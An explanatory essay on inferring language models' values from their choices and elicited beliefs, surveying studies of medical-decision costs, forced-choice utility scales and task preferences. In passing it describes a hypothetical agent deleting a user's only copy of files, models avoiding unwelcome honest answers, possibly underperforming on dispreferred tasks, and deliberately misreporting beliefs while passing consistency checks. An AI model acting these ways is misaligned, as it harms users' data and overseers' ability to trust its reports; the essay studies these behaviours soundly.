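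John McDowell, in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. On his view, a kind person who sees a situation properly already sees what to do, and doesn't need to add a desire to help to a set of neutral facts. This challenges the division of a choice into probabilities and utilities. For McDowell, an agent that registers the possible loss but gives it little weight would not have fully seen it. The division is still useful to a developer, who needs to know whether more information would change what the agent does.

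Other philosophers ask when ignorance excuses someone. Holly Smith discusses a doctor in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, because he hasn't read the journal that reported the danger. He means well when he treats the baby, so he seems to be to blame for his earlier failure to read. Gideon Rosen argues in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that people can be blamed for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance goes back to a moment when they knowingly did wrong. The agent that weighs the loss at 20 never knowingly did wrong, because skipping the search was the right choice by its own weights.

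Angela Smith, in *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), denies that such a moment is necessary. She describes forgetting a close friend's birthday. She never chose to forget it, but she argues that others can still criticise her because what people notice and remember reflects what they judge important. On her view, the folder agent's fault would be how little the files matter to it.

But people also fail to notice things they care about. In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while collecting her children from school, gets caught up in a long dispute there, and forgets the dog. Sher holds her responsible, but not because she secretly cares too little about it. So we can blame someone for a lapse without inferring anything about how they weigh outcomes. An observer of an AI system needs grounds for that inference, whichever view of blame is right.

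### What models notice unprompted

Most moral tests of language models point out the facts that matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six models with non-expert humans and professional philosophers on five abilities, including picking out morally relevant features, weighing them, and recognising when more information is needed. On standard ethical vignettes, the models generally did better than the non-experts. In a second experiment, they hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than the humans.

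The reversal suggests that good answers to standard vignettes overstate what a model would notice by itself. It doesn't show why the models missed things, since irrelevant detail makes things harder to notice whether or not a system cares about them. Participants also knew they were making a moral assessment, whereas an agent asked to free disk space has no such cue.

A model's failure to notice may also be a habit left by training. Suppose a coding agent trains on disposable machines where every file has a copy elsewhere. Searching for copies takes time and never changes the best action, so training that rewards speed will discourage it. On a user's computer, the agent may still take for granted that each file has a second copy, even though it weighs the loss of an only copy at 100. Its inattention would then come from what training rewarded rather than from how it weighs the user's files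 now.

Changing the stakes or how much effort searching takes can help distinguish such a habit from a lack of concern. The table leaves out random slips.

| The agent | Search costs 1 | Search costs 0.5 | Search costs 1, loss doubled | Learns it is the only copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes no error | searches | searches | searches | archives |
| weighs the loss at 20 | deletes | searches | searches | archives |
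| puts q at 0.01 | deletes | searches | searches | archives |
| never searches, from habit | deletes | deletes | deletes | archives |
| gives the loss no weight | deletes | deletes | deletes | deletes |

If an agent starts to search once searching takes less effort, it had left the facts unexamined because they weren't worth the effort to it. If it never starts, it may be acting out of habit or may not care at all. Telling it that the folder is the only copy, and seeing whether it then acts differently, distinguishes these two explanations.

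Changing the value of the files is less reliable than changing how much effort a search takes. An agent has to notice that the files are more valuable before it can decide to search for them, so an agent that gives little weight to losing them may not react. A prompt that stresses the files' value may also remind the agent that it could lose them, which could break the habit and make the habit look like a lack of concern. A faster search tool is less of a reminder.

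Neither change helps an observer distinguish the agent that weighs the loss at 20 from the one that sets q at 0.01. The first stops searching at a cost of 0.9 and the second at 0.98, a difference too small to detect in noisy behaviour. To tell whether the agent skipped the search because it cared too little or because it thought the danger unlikely, an observer needs to know the agent's own probability that the folder is the only copy.

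## Eliciting a model's beliefs to recover its values

An observer can ask the agent for that probability. Choices reveal only the product of a probability and a utility, so an observer who knows the probability can divide it out. Suppose the agent deletes the folder more often than archiving it. In separate runs, the observer shows the agent the same evidence and asks how likely the folder is to be the only copy. If the agent answers 1%, it has misjudged the risk and its values may be fine. If it answers 5%, it must weigh the loss at less than 40.

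An elicited belief is a probability that a system reports when asked. Economists who elicit beliefs from people often pay for accurate reports, which works because people want money. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that it is hard to justify assuming a particular utility function for a language model. Asking people for a probability can also change what they do next, but an observer can avoid this problem with a model by asking it in one run and watching it decide in another.

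### From a threshold to a cost ratio

The method is simplest when there are two actions and two possible mistakes. A doctor who treats a healthy patient makes a false positive, which costs c_FP, and one who leaves an ill patient untreated makes a false negative, which costs c_FN. If the patient is ill with probability p, treating costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average and not treating costs p × c_FN. Treating is therefore better when:

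p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the example of a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support is a loss of 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out is a loss of 1,000, so support is the better choice when the probability of dropout is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. For the folder, archiving wastes 2 if another copy exists, and deleting the only copy is 98 worse than archiving it, so the threshold is 2/100, or 2%, as before. For the agent that weighs the loss at 20, the threshold is 10%.

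The observer can work backwards from the threshold to the losses. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that only one number about the losses matters, even if each of the four combinations of action and state has a different loss. Decisions depend on how much worse the wrong action is than the right one in each state, and only the ratio of these two differences matters because multiplying both by the same positive number changes no decision.

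They also show that the observer learns nothing about this number if the right answer is always obvious. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whom a perfect test has cleared, so the observer can't learn from that decision how someone weighs freedom against public health. A decision about a traveller with symptoms and no test result is more informative. The observer needs to see fewer decisions when more cases fall near the agent's threshold.

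Real choices are noisy, so the observer fits a curve instead of looking for a sharp switch. Under the softmax rule:

log [P(treat) / P(don't treat)] = α × [p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP]

The right-hand side is a straight line in p that crosses zero at the threshold. The observer chooses the costs that make the recorded decisions most probable, given the elicited beliefs. Doubling both costs and halving α gives the same line, so the decisions identify only the ratio c_FN/c_FP. The observer can therefore assign the folder's loss a number such as 20 only relative to the 2 that archiving wastes.

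If we leave aside the option of doing nothing, the log odds of archiving the folder are α × (qL − 2). With α = 1, an agent that weighs the loss at L = 100 archives half the folders when it reports q = 2% and 88% of them when it reports 4%. An agent with L = 20 archives the same shares at 10% and 20%.

The softmax rule is usually an approximation. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), it is exact when a model must state its choice in a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step, because the model picks its next token by that rule. But this doesn't show that the numbers in the rule are expected utilities, because any set of choice probabilities above zero fits the rule with some set of numbers. The paper provides better evidence by testing the estimates against known levels of risk aversion. An open-source model was trained to each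 of two chosen levels, and the estimates recovered both precisely from choices the model hadn't seen in training. The choices were between investment portfolios, and the model answered without reasoning first.

### Fitting costs to medical decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest application to language models. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two tasks used real patient records, and the other two used probability models specified by clinicians.

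For each patient, one prompt asked the model for the probability p that the patient had the condition. Another asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it couldn't decide, the researchers counted that as deferring, which has its own cost, c_D. Deferring has the lowest expected cost when p is between c_D/c_FN and 1 − c_D/c_FP, where c_FN and c_FP are the costs of a false negative and a false positive. If a false positive costs 3, a false negative 6 and deferring 1, a model should defer when p is between 17% and 67%.

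Yamin and colleagues then checked how often each decision had the lowest expected cost, given the elicited belief and the fitted costs. They repeated the check with costs that the models reported, either for the condition in general or for the particular patient. They also added a probability to the decision prompt, either the model's own earlier answer or the true probability, and fitted the costs again.

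| Share of decisions that matched | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| self-reported costs, general | 24% | 58% | 55% | 41% |
| self-reported costs, this patient | 28% | 58% | 60% | 32% |
| fitted costs | 82% | 75% | 61% | 73% |
| fitted costs, own probability in prompt | 87% | 100% | 85% | 95% |
| fitted costs, true probability in prompt | 90% | 99% | 91% | 99% |

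The fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the self-reported costs for three of the four models. For Llama, the advantage is tiny, and in three of its four tasks, one of its self-reports matched more decisions than the fitted costs did. This can happen because the fit maximises the probability of the decisions, not the number of matches.

The comparison also favours the fitted costs, since they come from the decisions they are matched against. The question about costs asked what the relative costs *should* be, in its general version for a system that supports clinical decisions, and a model can answer that sensibly without describing its own decisions. The result is good evidence that an observer shouldn't use such answers in place of fitted costs, but weaker evidence that models can't describe how they decide.

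A high match can also come from a very simple policy. In some tasks the models almost always deferred, so the fitted cost of deferring was close to zero. A cost that low predicts deferral for almost every patient, which is usually correct. But a model that always defers reveals very little about how it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, for the same reason that obvious cases are uninformative.

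### Telling a model the costs or the probabilities

If the fitted costs and elicited beliefs describe two separate parts of a decision, changing one part should have a predictable effect. Yamin and colleagues tested this by telling the models which costs to use. The fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the instructed ones, but some stopped short, some overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way. The share that moved the wrong way was 12.5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and highest for DeepSeek.

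They then measured how much each instruction reduced the total cost of the model's decisions, using the instructed costs and the patients' true diagnoses. To predict the reduction, they simulated an agent that kept the elicited beliefs but replaced the fitted costs with the instructed ones. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56. When the simulated agent used costs fitted to the model's decisions after the instruction, the correlation rose to 0.91.

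The researchers could have made the prediction behind the 0.56 before giving the instruction. The 0.91 isn't a real prediction, because it uses the same decisions it accounts for, but it shows that the models' behaviour after the instruction still looked like the old beliefs combined with some set of costs. Most of the error in the original predictions therefore came from models adopting the wrong costs.

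When given the true probability of the condition, the models behaved as if deferring had become more costly relative to a wrong diagnosis, though this information should have changed only their beliefs, not their costs. When the simulated agent used the true probabilities but kept its fitted costs, the correlation between predicted and actual reductions was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the simulation also used costs fitted to the new decisions.

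The models also became more decisive when the prompt contained only their own earlier estimate, so the new information may not explain the change. The fitted costs changed substantially in this case too. Perhaps, as in Elga and Rayo's theory, a model could access the probability when asked about it but not when making a diagnosis. Or perhaps including an estimate in the prompt makes a model more willing to say that it can decide. In either case, the change in fitted costs doesn't necessarily mean that the model changed how bad it considers each error.

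The same could happen with the folder. Suppose an agent reports 5% and usually deletes the folder, but usually archives it when the prompt includes the agent's own 5% estimate. The observer would conclude that the agent weighs the loss at less than 40 in one version of the task and more than 40 in the other. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's method assumes that stating a probability does not change the utilities, but in these experiments, the costs the observer would have to use in place of utilities changed.

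Instructions about costs changed mostly the fitted costs, while information about probabilities changed both the fitted costs and the fitted beliefs, so an observer can separate beliefs from values better in the first case. A developer who gives an agent better information and sees better decisions therefore can't conclude that a false belief was the only problem.

### Whether a reported probability works as a belief

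All of these estimates assume that the model used the probability it reported to make its decision. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* gives two conditions that a report must meet if the model could have done so, and checking them doesn't require knowing the model's utilities. The conditions apply to any agent that roughly maximises expected utility, including one that follows the softmax rule and one that partly sticks to a default policy.

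The first condition is that the report contains everything the agent knows about the outcome that affects its choice. Once the observer knows the report, the action must add nothing:

P(outcome | report, action) = P(outcome | report)

Suppose an agent reports a 5% chance that each folder is an only copy, but acts on 1% for half of them and 9% for the other half. If it weighs the loss of an only copy at 100 and α = 1, it archives 27% of the low-risk folders and nearly all the high-risk ones, or 63% overall. An observer who believes the reported 5% will infer that the agent weighs the loss at about 51. Checking this condition would expose the problem if the agent's private estimates are at all accurate, because the archived folders would turn out to be only copies more often than the deleted ones.

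The second condition is that choices respond to the report in a consistent direction. Write q_a(p) for the share of cases in which the agent takes action a when it reports p, and d_a for how much better that action is if the condition is present than if it is absent. As p rises, this sum must not fall:

Σₐ q_a(p) × d_a

The test checks whether any values of d_a make this true, so the observer doesn't need to know the utilities. For a doctor, d_a is positive for treating, negative for not treating, and in between for deferring.

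The researchers ran both tests on the same four tasks and four model settings, with 200 patients per task and five repetitions. All 16 combinations failed the first condition, so the models' decisions carried information about the diagnosis that their reported probabilities left out. The amount was often small. Knowing the decision reduced the average error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% or 6% for DeepSeek and both GPT-5 settings, and by 15% for Llama. Recalibrating the reported probabilities did not fix this. In the test of the second condition, choices rose clearly with the reported probability in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six others were consistent with the condition but did not show a clear rise at every step, and Llama's choices in the fever task violated it.

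A model can fail the test without withholding anything it knew. For example, an agent might truly believe that every folder has a 5% chance of being the only copy, but care more about photographs than about other files. If photographs are in fact more often the only copy, the folders it archives will be too. The test then counts the agent's concern for photographs as hidden knowledge. The paper deliberately doesn't let utilities depend on details of the case, because otherwise any behaviour would fit some utility function.

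Passing is even less informative. If a model meets both conditions, some nearly rational agent that believed the reported probabilities would have produced the same data. The paper notes that passing only fails to refute the report, and that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport and still pass.

A more ordinary problem for an observer who wants to infer costs is that the conditions don't constrain the scale of the reports. Suppose an agent reports odds five times as high as the odds it acts on. Its reports contain the same information as undistorted ones and still rise with its private estimates, so they meet both conditions equally well. But the fitted cost ratio comes out five times too low, so an agent that weighs the loss at 100 again looks much like the one that weighs it at 20.

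Random errors in the reported probabilities affect the estimates much less. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical fitted ratio from the unprompted decisions changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports per patient changed it by less than 2%. These checks don't address reports that are wrong in the same direction every time.

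Another possibility is that the stakes change the probability a model reports. When a prompt stated how bad each error would be before asking for a probability, Llama's answers differed from its usual ones by about 0.22, about twice the variation between repeated answers to the standard prompt. The answers of GPT-5 with high reasoning differed by only 0.11, little more than its usual variation. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* studies smaller models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and measures this shift separately from the failure to act on the reported probability. Before the paper's training, the models had both problems. Training them to keep the estimate they gave from the evidence alone, and to choose the action it implied, made them substantially more consistent, even in subject areas they hadn't trained on.

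### One belief behind sixteen answers

Instead of trusting a single report, an observer can treat every answer as a noisy measurement of the same belief. This is what Smolin and Wilder did when they asked for 16 outputs in each case. They call the belief z, a number between 0 and 1. The reported probability varies around z, and each yes-or-no decision j follows its own curve:

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = a_j + b_j × log [z / (1 − z)]

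They required b_j to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The threshold for that decision is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer either way.

For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, which is encouraging for anyone who can ask only one question. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, did not improve the predictions. The approach also held up for the strongest models in a harder test, in which the researchers fitted the curves to some kinds of decision and subject areas and then predicted others.

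The scale of z is still an assumption. Smolin and Wilder set it so that the average reported probability equals the belief, so a model that always reports odds five times too high gets a z that is too high. Their prompts that state how to weigh the two kinds of error offer a partial check. These prompts describe the same decision in three ways: act if the probability is at least 33%, treat a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. The strongest model's thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet, so someone who saw only their bets would have concluded that they gave more weight to false alarms.

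The check works if the model uses its beliefs the same way when nobody states a threshold. A model told to act when its probability is above 33% may write down a probability and compare it with the threshold. A coding agent freeing disk space has no such instruction and may never produce a number.

A model's beliefs can also differ between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. An agent may therefore conclude that q = 0.01 in one run and delete the folder, but conclude that q = 0.09 in another and archive it. If the observer asks in a third run and gets 0.05, that may be a fair average, but the agent didn't hold that belief when it made either choice.

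An observer can reduce this problem by copying the agent's reasoning up to the decision and then asking the agent for its probability. Smolin and Wilder generally predicted a model's answers better from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from ones that followed different reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value, so asking in a separate run is still useful but less precise.

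### When the model overlooks a consequence

Even a perfect report of the probability leaves out what the model failed to consider. Suppose a model decides whether to give patients a drug that lowers blood sugar. Leaving an ill patient untreated has a loss of 6. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of 3, of which 1 is for the wasted treatment and 2 is for dangerously low blood sugar, a side effect the model never considers.

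| | False positive | False negative | Treats above | Ratio of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| considers the side effect | 3 | 6 | 33% | 2 |
| overlooks the side effect | 1 | 6 | 14% | 6 |

For a patient with a 20% chance of being ill, the model compares an expected harm of 0.8 from treating with 1.2 from not treating, so it gives the drug. The expected harm from treating is actually 2.4, because the drug has a side effect the model doesn't consider. An observer who infers the model's weights from many such decisions finds that it counts a missed illness as 6 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, and concludes that it gives missed illness three times the weight it should. The observer has mistaken the model's limited awareness for an error in its values. The model gives missed illness exactly the right weight, and might give the side effect the right weight too if it considered it.

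No test described so far would detect this. The model reports its true belief about the illness, its choices rise with that belief, and every decision matches the fitted costs. It behaves exactly like a model that knows about the side effect and cares much less about it. Eliciting the belief doesn't help either, because the observer asked about the illness and the mistake was about the drug.

Misidentifying the cause of the model's error would lead to a harmful fix. A developer could move the threshold to 33% by training the model to give a missed illness a weight of 2 instead of 6. The model would then make the right decisions about this drug. But for a safer drug without the side effect, the right threshold is 14%, and the retrained model would leave a patient with a 25% chance of illness untreated. If the model later learned about the original drug's side effect, its threshold for that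 drug would rise to 3/(3 + 2), or 60%.

The distortion depends on how much of a cost the model overlooks. Missing two thirds of the cost of a false positive triples the fitted ratio, while missing half would double it. Overlooking part of the cost of a false negative lowers the ratio. If the model considers the side effect in only some runs, its threshold is 33% in those and 14% in the rest. An observer who fits a single curve to all the runs would get a threshold somewhere in between and treat the variation as noise. If the fitted threshold were 24%, for instance, the observer would infer a ratio of about 3.2, which the model does not use in any run.

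Overlooking a side effect changes the costs that a decision-maker minimises, which are what an observer is trying to estimate. Ignoring evidence, such as one of a patient's test results, instead affects how likely the decision-maker thinks each state is. Laidlaw and Russell show that the observer can still recover the exact costs when the decision-maker ignores some features of a case, provided that the observer knows which ones or that certain other conditions hold.

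Limited awareness may also explain part of the gap between fitted and self-reported costs. When asked about the cost of each error, a model may think through what could go wrong and mention consequences that it doesn't consider while deciding. In the diagnosis tasks, the models reported a higher cost for false negatives, relative to false positives, than their decisions implied. They could have overlooked some of the harm of a missed diagnosis when they decided, but they could equally have been aware of that harm and given it little weight, or reported what the costs should be instead of the costs they used.

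The folder example shows what happens when the model overlooks the event that the observer asks about. One agent never conceived that the folder might be the only copy. In a separate run, the observer asks it how likely that is. The question makes the agent aware of the possibility, and it sensibly answers 5%. Nobody mentions copies in the runs where the agent frees disk space, so it still deletes the folder in 88% of them. The observer combines the 5% with that rate and, taking α to be 1, infers that the agent gives the loss a weight of zero, when the actual weight is 100.

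In this case, the observer can at least see that the agent's reported probability rises and falls with the evidence across many folders, while its deletion rate stays the same. This is a reason to doubt that the report had anything to do with the choice, but it isn't proof, because an agent that thinks about copies every time and doesn't care about losing them would also delete at a constant rate.

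## Forced choices between tasks and outcomes

Many studies of language models' values have a model choose between two options, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and turn the choices into a scale of utilities. The scale shows how the model values the outcomes only if the model foresaw what each option involved.

### From pairs to a scale

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option i a score βᵢ, and assumes that:

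P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

This is the softmax rule for two options, with a score in place of α times the expected utility. Only differences between scores matter, so the observer can set any one score to zero. Researchers often multiply the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to get Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. An option that leads another by 400 points has ten-to-one odds of being chosen over it.

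Suppose a developer offers an agent three jobs: explaining a concept, cleaning up a disk, and sorting a list. The agent picks explaining over cleaning in 73% of runs, and cleaning over sorting in 73%. The log odds of 73% are about 1, so with sorting at 0, cleaning scores 1 and explaining scores 2. With these scores, the agent should pick explaining over sorting in about 88% of runs. If it does so in only 60%, no three scores fit all its choices, and a single scale describes the agent poorly.

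Models often favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. The observer can allow for this with a position term b:

log odds of choosing the first option = β_first − β_second + b

If b = 1, the agent picks explaining over cleaning in 88% of runs when explaining is listed first and in 50% when it is listed second. An observer who always listed explaining first would estimate the gap between the two jobs as 2 instead of 1.

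Another test counts intransitive cycles, which no ranking allows. For example, the agent might pick explaining over cleaning, cleaning over sorting, and sorting over explaining. An agent that tosses a coin for every pair produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples. An agent whose scores never change can also produce cycles, because its choices are noisy. With the scores above and no position bias, it has a 13% chance of producing one if it chooses once from each pair.

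A low count of cycles shows that the choices fit a ranking, but not how well the agent understood the options. If it never occurs to an agent that the folder might hold the only copy of its files, the agent will very consistently rank deleting the folder above archiving it.

### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made this method prominent in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which "implied" state of the world they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Each pair got 20 answers, ten for each order of the two descriptions.

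They fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this formula lets an AI system be surer about some outcomes than others. The researchers needed only about 9,000 of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs because they focused on pairs that looked close.

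The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy rose with models' scores on a general knowledge test, and preference cycles fell below 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. They reported, for example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

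That ratio is an inference from many choices. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for the utility of N lives:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

The constant b is specific to each country. If two countries share the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a), so it depends heavily on how strongly the model responds to the number of people. If a is 0.1 and the constants differ by 0.23, the exchange rate is ten to one, but a model whose variances add up to 1 would choose one life in the favoured country over one life in the other only 59% of the time. With the same gap and a equal to 1, the rate is 1.26 to one. A large exchange rate may therefore reflect a slight preference between countries in a model that barely responds to how many people are involved.

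The prompts also don't describe the current state of the world, so each model relies on its own beliefs about it. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign a low utility to "cancer has been cured" because that outcome would be nothing new. An observer would mistake this false belief for a lack of concern about cancer. The researchers report little distortion of this kind in practice but recommend studying it further.

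### Forced answers and indifference

The main published criticism is that a forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used rating scales to ask about the same countries. The ratings were fairly uniform across countries when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but a hierarchy appeared when it didn't. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their preferences in general terms and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". They gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Excluding "depends" is especially problematic because that answer may mean the model cannot tell what an option would lead to.

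Mazeika and colleagues' analysis of order effects is a partial defence. They argue that a model with no preference between two outcomes tends to give the same letter whatever their order, so averaging the two orders gives each outcome 50%. GPT-4o, for instance, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but chose the same outcome in both orders when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging also made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models.

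This shows that the content still mattered, but it doesn't show that the model was indifferent when its choice depended on the letter. A position bias, whatever its cause, has the most influence on close choices. Suppose the model prefers one outcome to another by 1 on the log-odds scale, and the position term is 3. The model picks the preferred outcome in 98% of runs when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which looks like near indifference, but a Bradley-Terry model with a position term recovers the difference of 1, which corresponds to picking the preferred outcome 73% of the time without position bias. The defence also doesn't answer the critics' strongest point, that a model may decline to rank two groups of people if it has the option.

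The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, reworded them, relabelled the options, or placed them after long records of coding work. These checks are good evidence that the results aren't accidents of wording, but they don't show which consequences the models foresaw, because a model that misses a consequence in one language will probably miss it in another.

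### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that models in most such studies answer questions about outcomes they will never face. They had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. They call these preferences revealed rather than stated. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a position term to the choices.

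In the first experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually picked the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This gap tended to be larger in models that scored higher on a general index of capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58, which could be chance.

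The prompt listed every item, so a model could easily see how much work each version involved. But it might have chosen 80 conversions over 160 because it cared about accuracy and expected to make mistakes in the longer list, not because the work was tedious. The comparison with creative tasks doesn't rule this out, because a metaphor has no single right answer.

The second experiment used questions from Quora. Wang and colleagues had also let each model write 20 essays on topics of its choice. Another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. From such free writing, the researchers derived 20 questions that might have prompted it. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine categories of Quora questions, often by hundreds of Elo points. However, a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote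 the others, so the preference could partly reflect writing style. The models also shared many other preferences, such as explaining concepts over making ethical judgments.

Wang and colleagues then estimated the effects of individual question features, holding the others constant. The table shows how often, given these effects, a model would choose a question with a feature over a comparable one at the baseline level. It also includes the average position effects for comparison.

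| Feature or position | Elo points | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| a very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| the honest answer is likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| obscene question | −463 | 7% |
| favoured position, questions, models that reason | 94 | 63% |
| favoured position, questions, models that don't | 230 | 79% |
| favoured position, occupational tasks, models that reason | 101 | 64% |
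| favoured position, occupational tasks, models that don't | 417 | 92% |

All 20 models avoided questions with unwelcome answers, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. Each model had labelled the questions itself, so the estimate concerns answers that the model would expect to be unwelcome, which removes one source of misperception. But the labels came from a separate prompt that asked directly about unwelcome truths. They show that a model could recognise when an answer would be unwelcome, but it may have chosen based on a related feature, such as whether the question was about the asker's personal failings.

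The position effects may also indicate what the models considered. A model had to write its choice on the first line, so one that doesn't reason beforehand chose before doing any of the work. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets models consider both options more fully. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason first, favoured the first occupational task by 964 points, or odds of 257 to one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two questions but the first of two occupational tasks. Subtracting an average position effect corrects the scores if the model compared both options and favoured one position, but not if it sometimes ignored an option altogether, because no single position term describes such limited consideration.

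The occupational tasks, from the GDPval set, are the hardest to interpret. Models preferred professional and technical work to real estate and retail, but they were told to judge each task by its description because any reference files would come later. A model that avoids a real-estate task may be wrong about what the files contain. Models also agreed less about these tasks than about the questions. The typical rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.53 for the tasks and 0.79 for the questions.

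More capable models produced fewer cycles in the Quora experiment, and this trend held after excluding models with strong position biases, with a correlation of −0.60. The correlation was weaker for occupational tasks, at −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

### Whether measured preferences predict behaviour

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles models endorsed with the choices they made in specific scenarios. The probability of following a principle changed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the comparisons are weak evidence of inconsistency. In one pair, the model first says whether people in general put looks before money when choosing a partner, then plays Peter, who must choose between two women. A model can believe that most people prefer looks and still have Peter choose money. Wang and colleagues add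 that the scenarios were hypothetical, so both halves of the comparison measured what models say.

A simple formula fits models' choices better than the models' stated reasons do. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each described by four ratings. A formula that weighted the ratings predicted 80% of new choices. The rating a model named as most important had the most influence in the formula only 61% of the time. The prompt stated all four ratings, so a missing option or consequence can't explain the mismatch, but it could occur because two ratings had nearly equal influence.

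Other studies used tests less like the original questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) found reliable correlations between models' stated preferences and how they moved around a virtual environment. The agreement was stronger for some models than others, and changes to the set-up altered the responses.

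Wang and colleagues, citing *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* by Slama and colleagues (2026), warn that models may steer users towards tasks the models prefer or put less effort into other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94% of held-out choices. However, according to Wang and colleagues, using these preferences to motivate better performance had no reliable effect.

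Whether a promised outcome motivates a model depends on the model's beliefs as well as its utilities. If the model expects working harder to raise the probability of the outcome by r, and the outcome is worth u, the extra work is worth r × u minus the effort. A model that doesn't expect its performance to change anything in the world has r = 0, and won't work harder however large u is. A model that already works as well as it can won't improve either. A lack of improvement could also mean that the utilities only describe answers to a questionnaire and play no part in other behaviour, but to conclude this, an observer would first have to show that the model believed the promise and could have done better.

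### Spelling out the consequences

A direct check is to offer each pair of options twice, once with only the descriptions and once with the consequences written out. Suppose the choice is between deleting a folder and archiving it, and the second version adds a one in twenty chance that no other copy exists. With α = 1, the agent that never conceived of an only copy favors deleting by 347 Elo points in the first version and archiving by 521 in the second. The agent that weighs the loss at 20 favors deleting by 174 points in both.

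If the ranking stays the same, the agent either already foresaw the consequence or gives it too little weight to change the ranking, and the ranking applies to the outcomes as described. If the ranking changes, the agent had first ranked the jobs as it pictured them. The added sentence might also hint that the developer wants caution, which the developer can test for by changing the stated probability. At a one in a hundred chance, an agent with the right values deletes in 73% of runs, since deletion is worth 9, while an agent that only follows the hint will archive at both probabilities.

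*Social Priors* (2026) varies one kind of consequence in this way, describing the same task as something a user needs, a third party will use, or nobody will read. It reuses the design in which models perform the task they pick, but also lets them decline both tasks and sets the utility of declining at zero. This gives the scale a meaningful zero. Two-way forced choices lack one because a model that dislikes both tasks must still rank one above the other.

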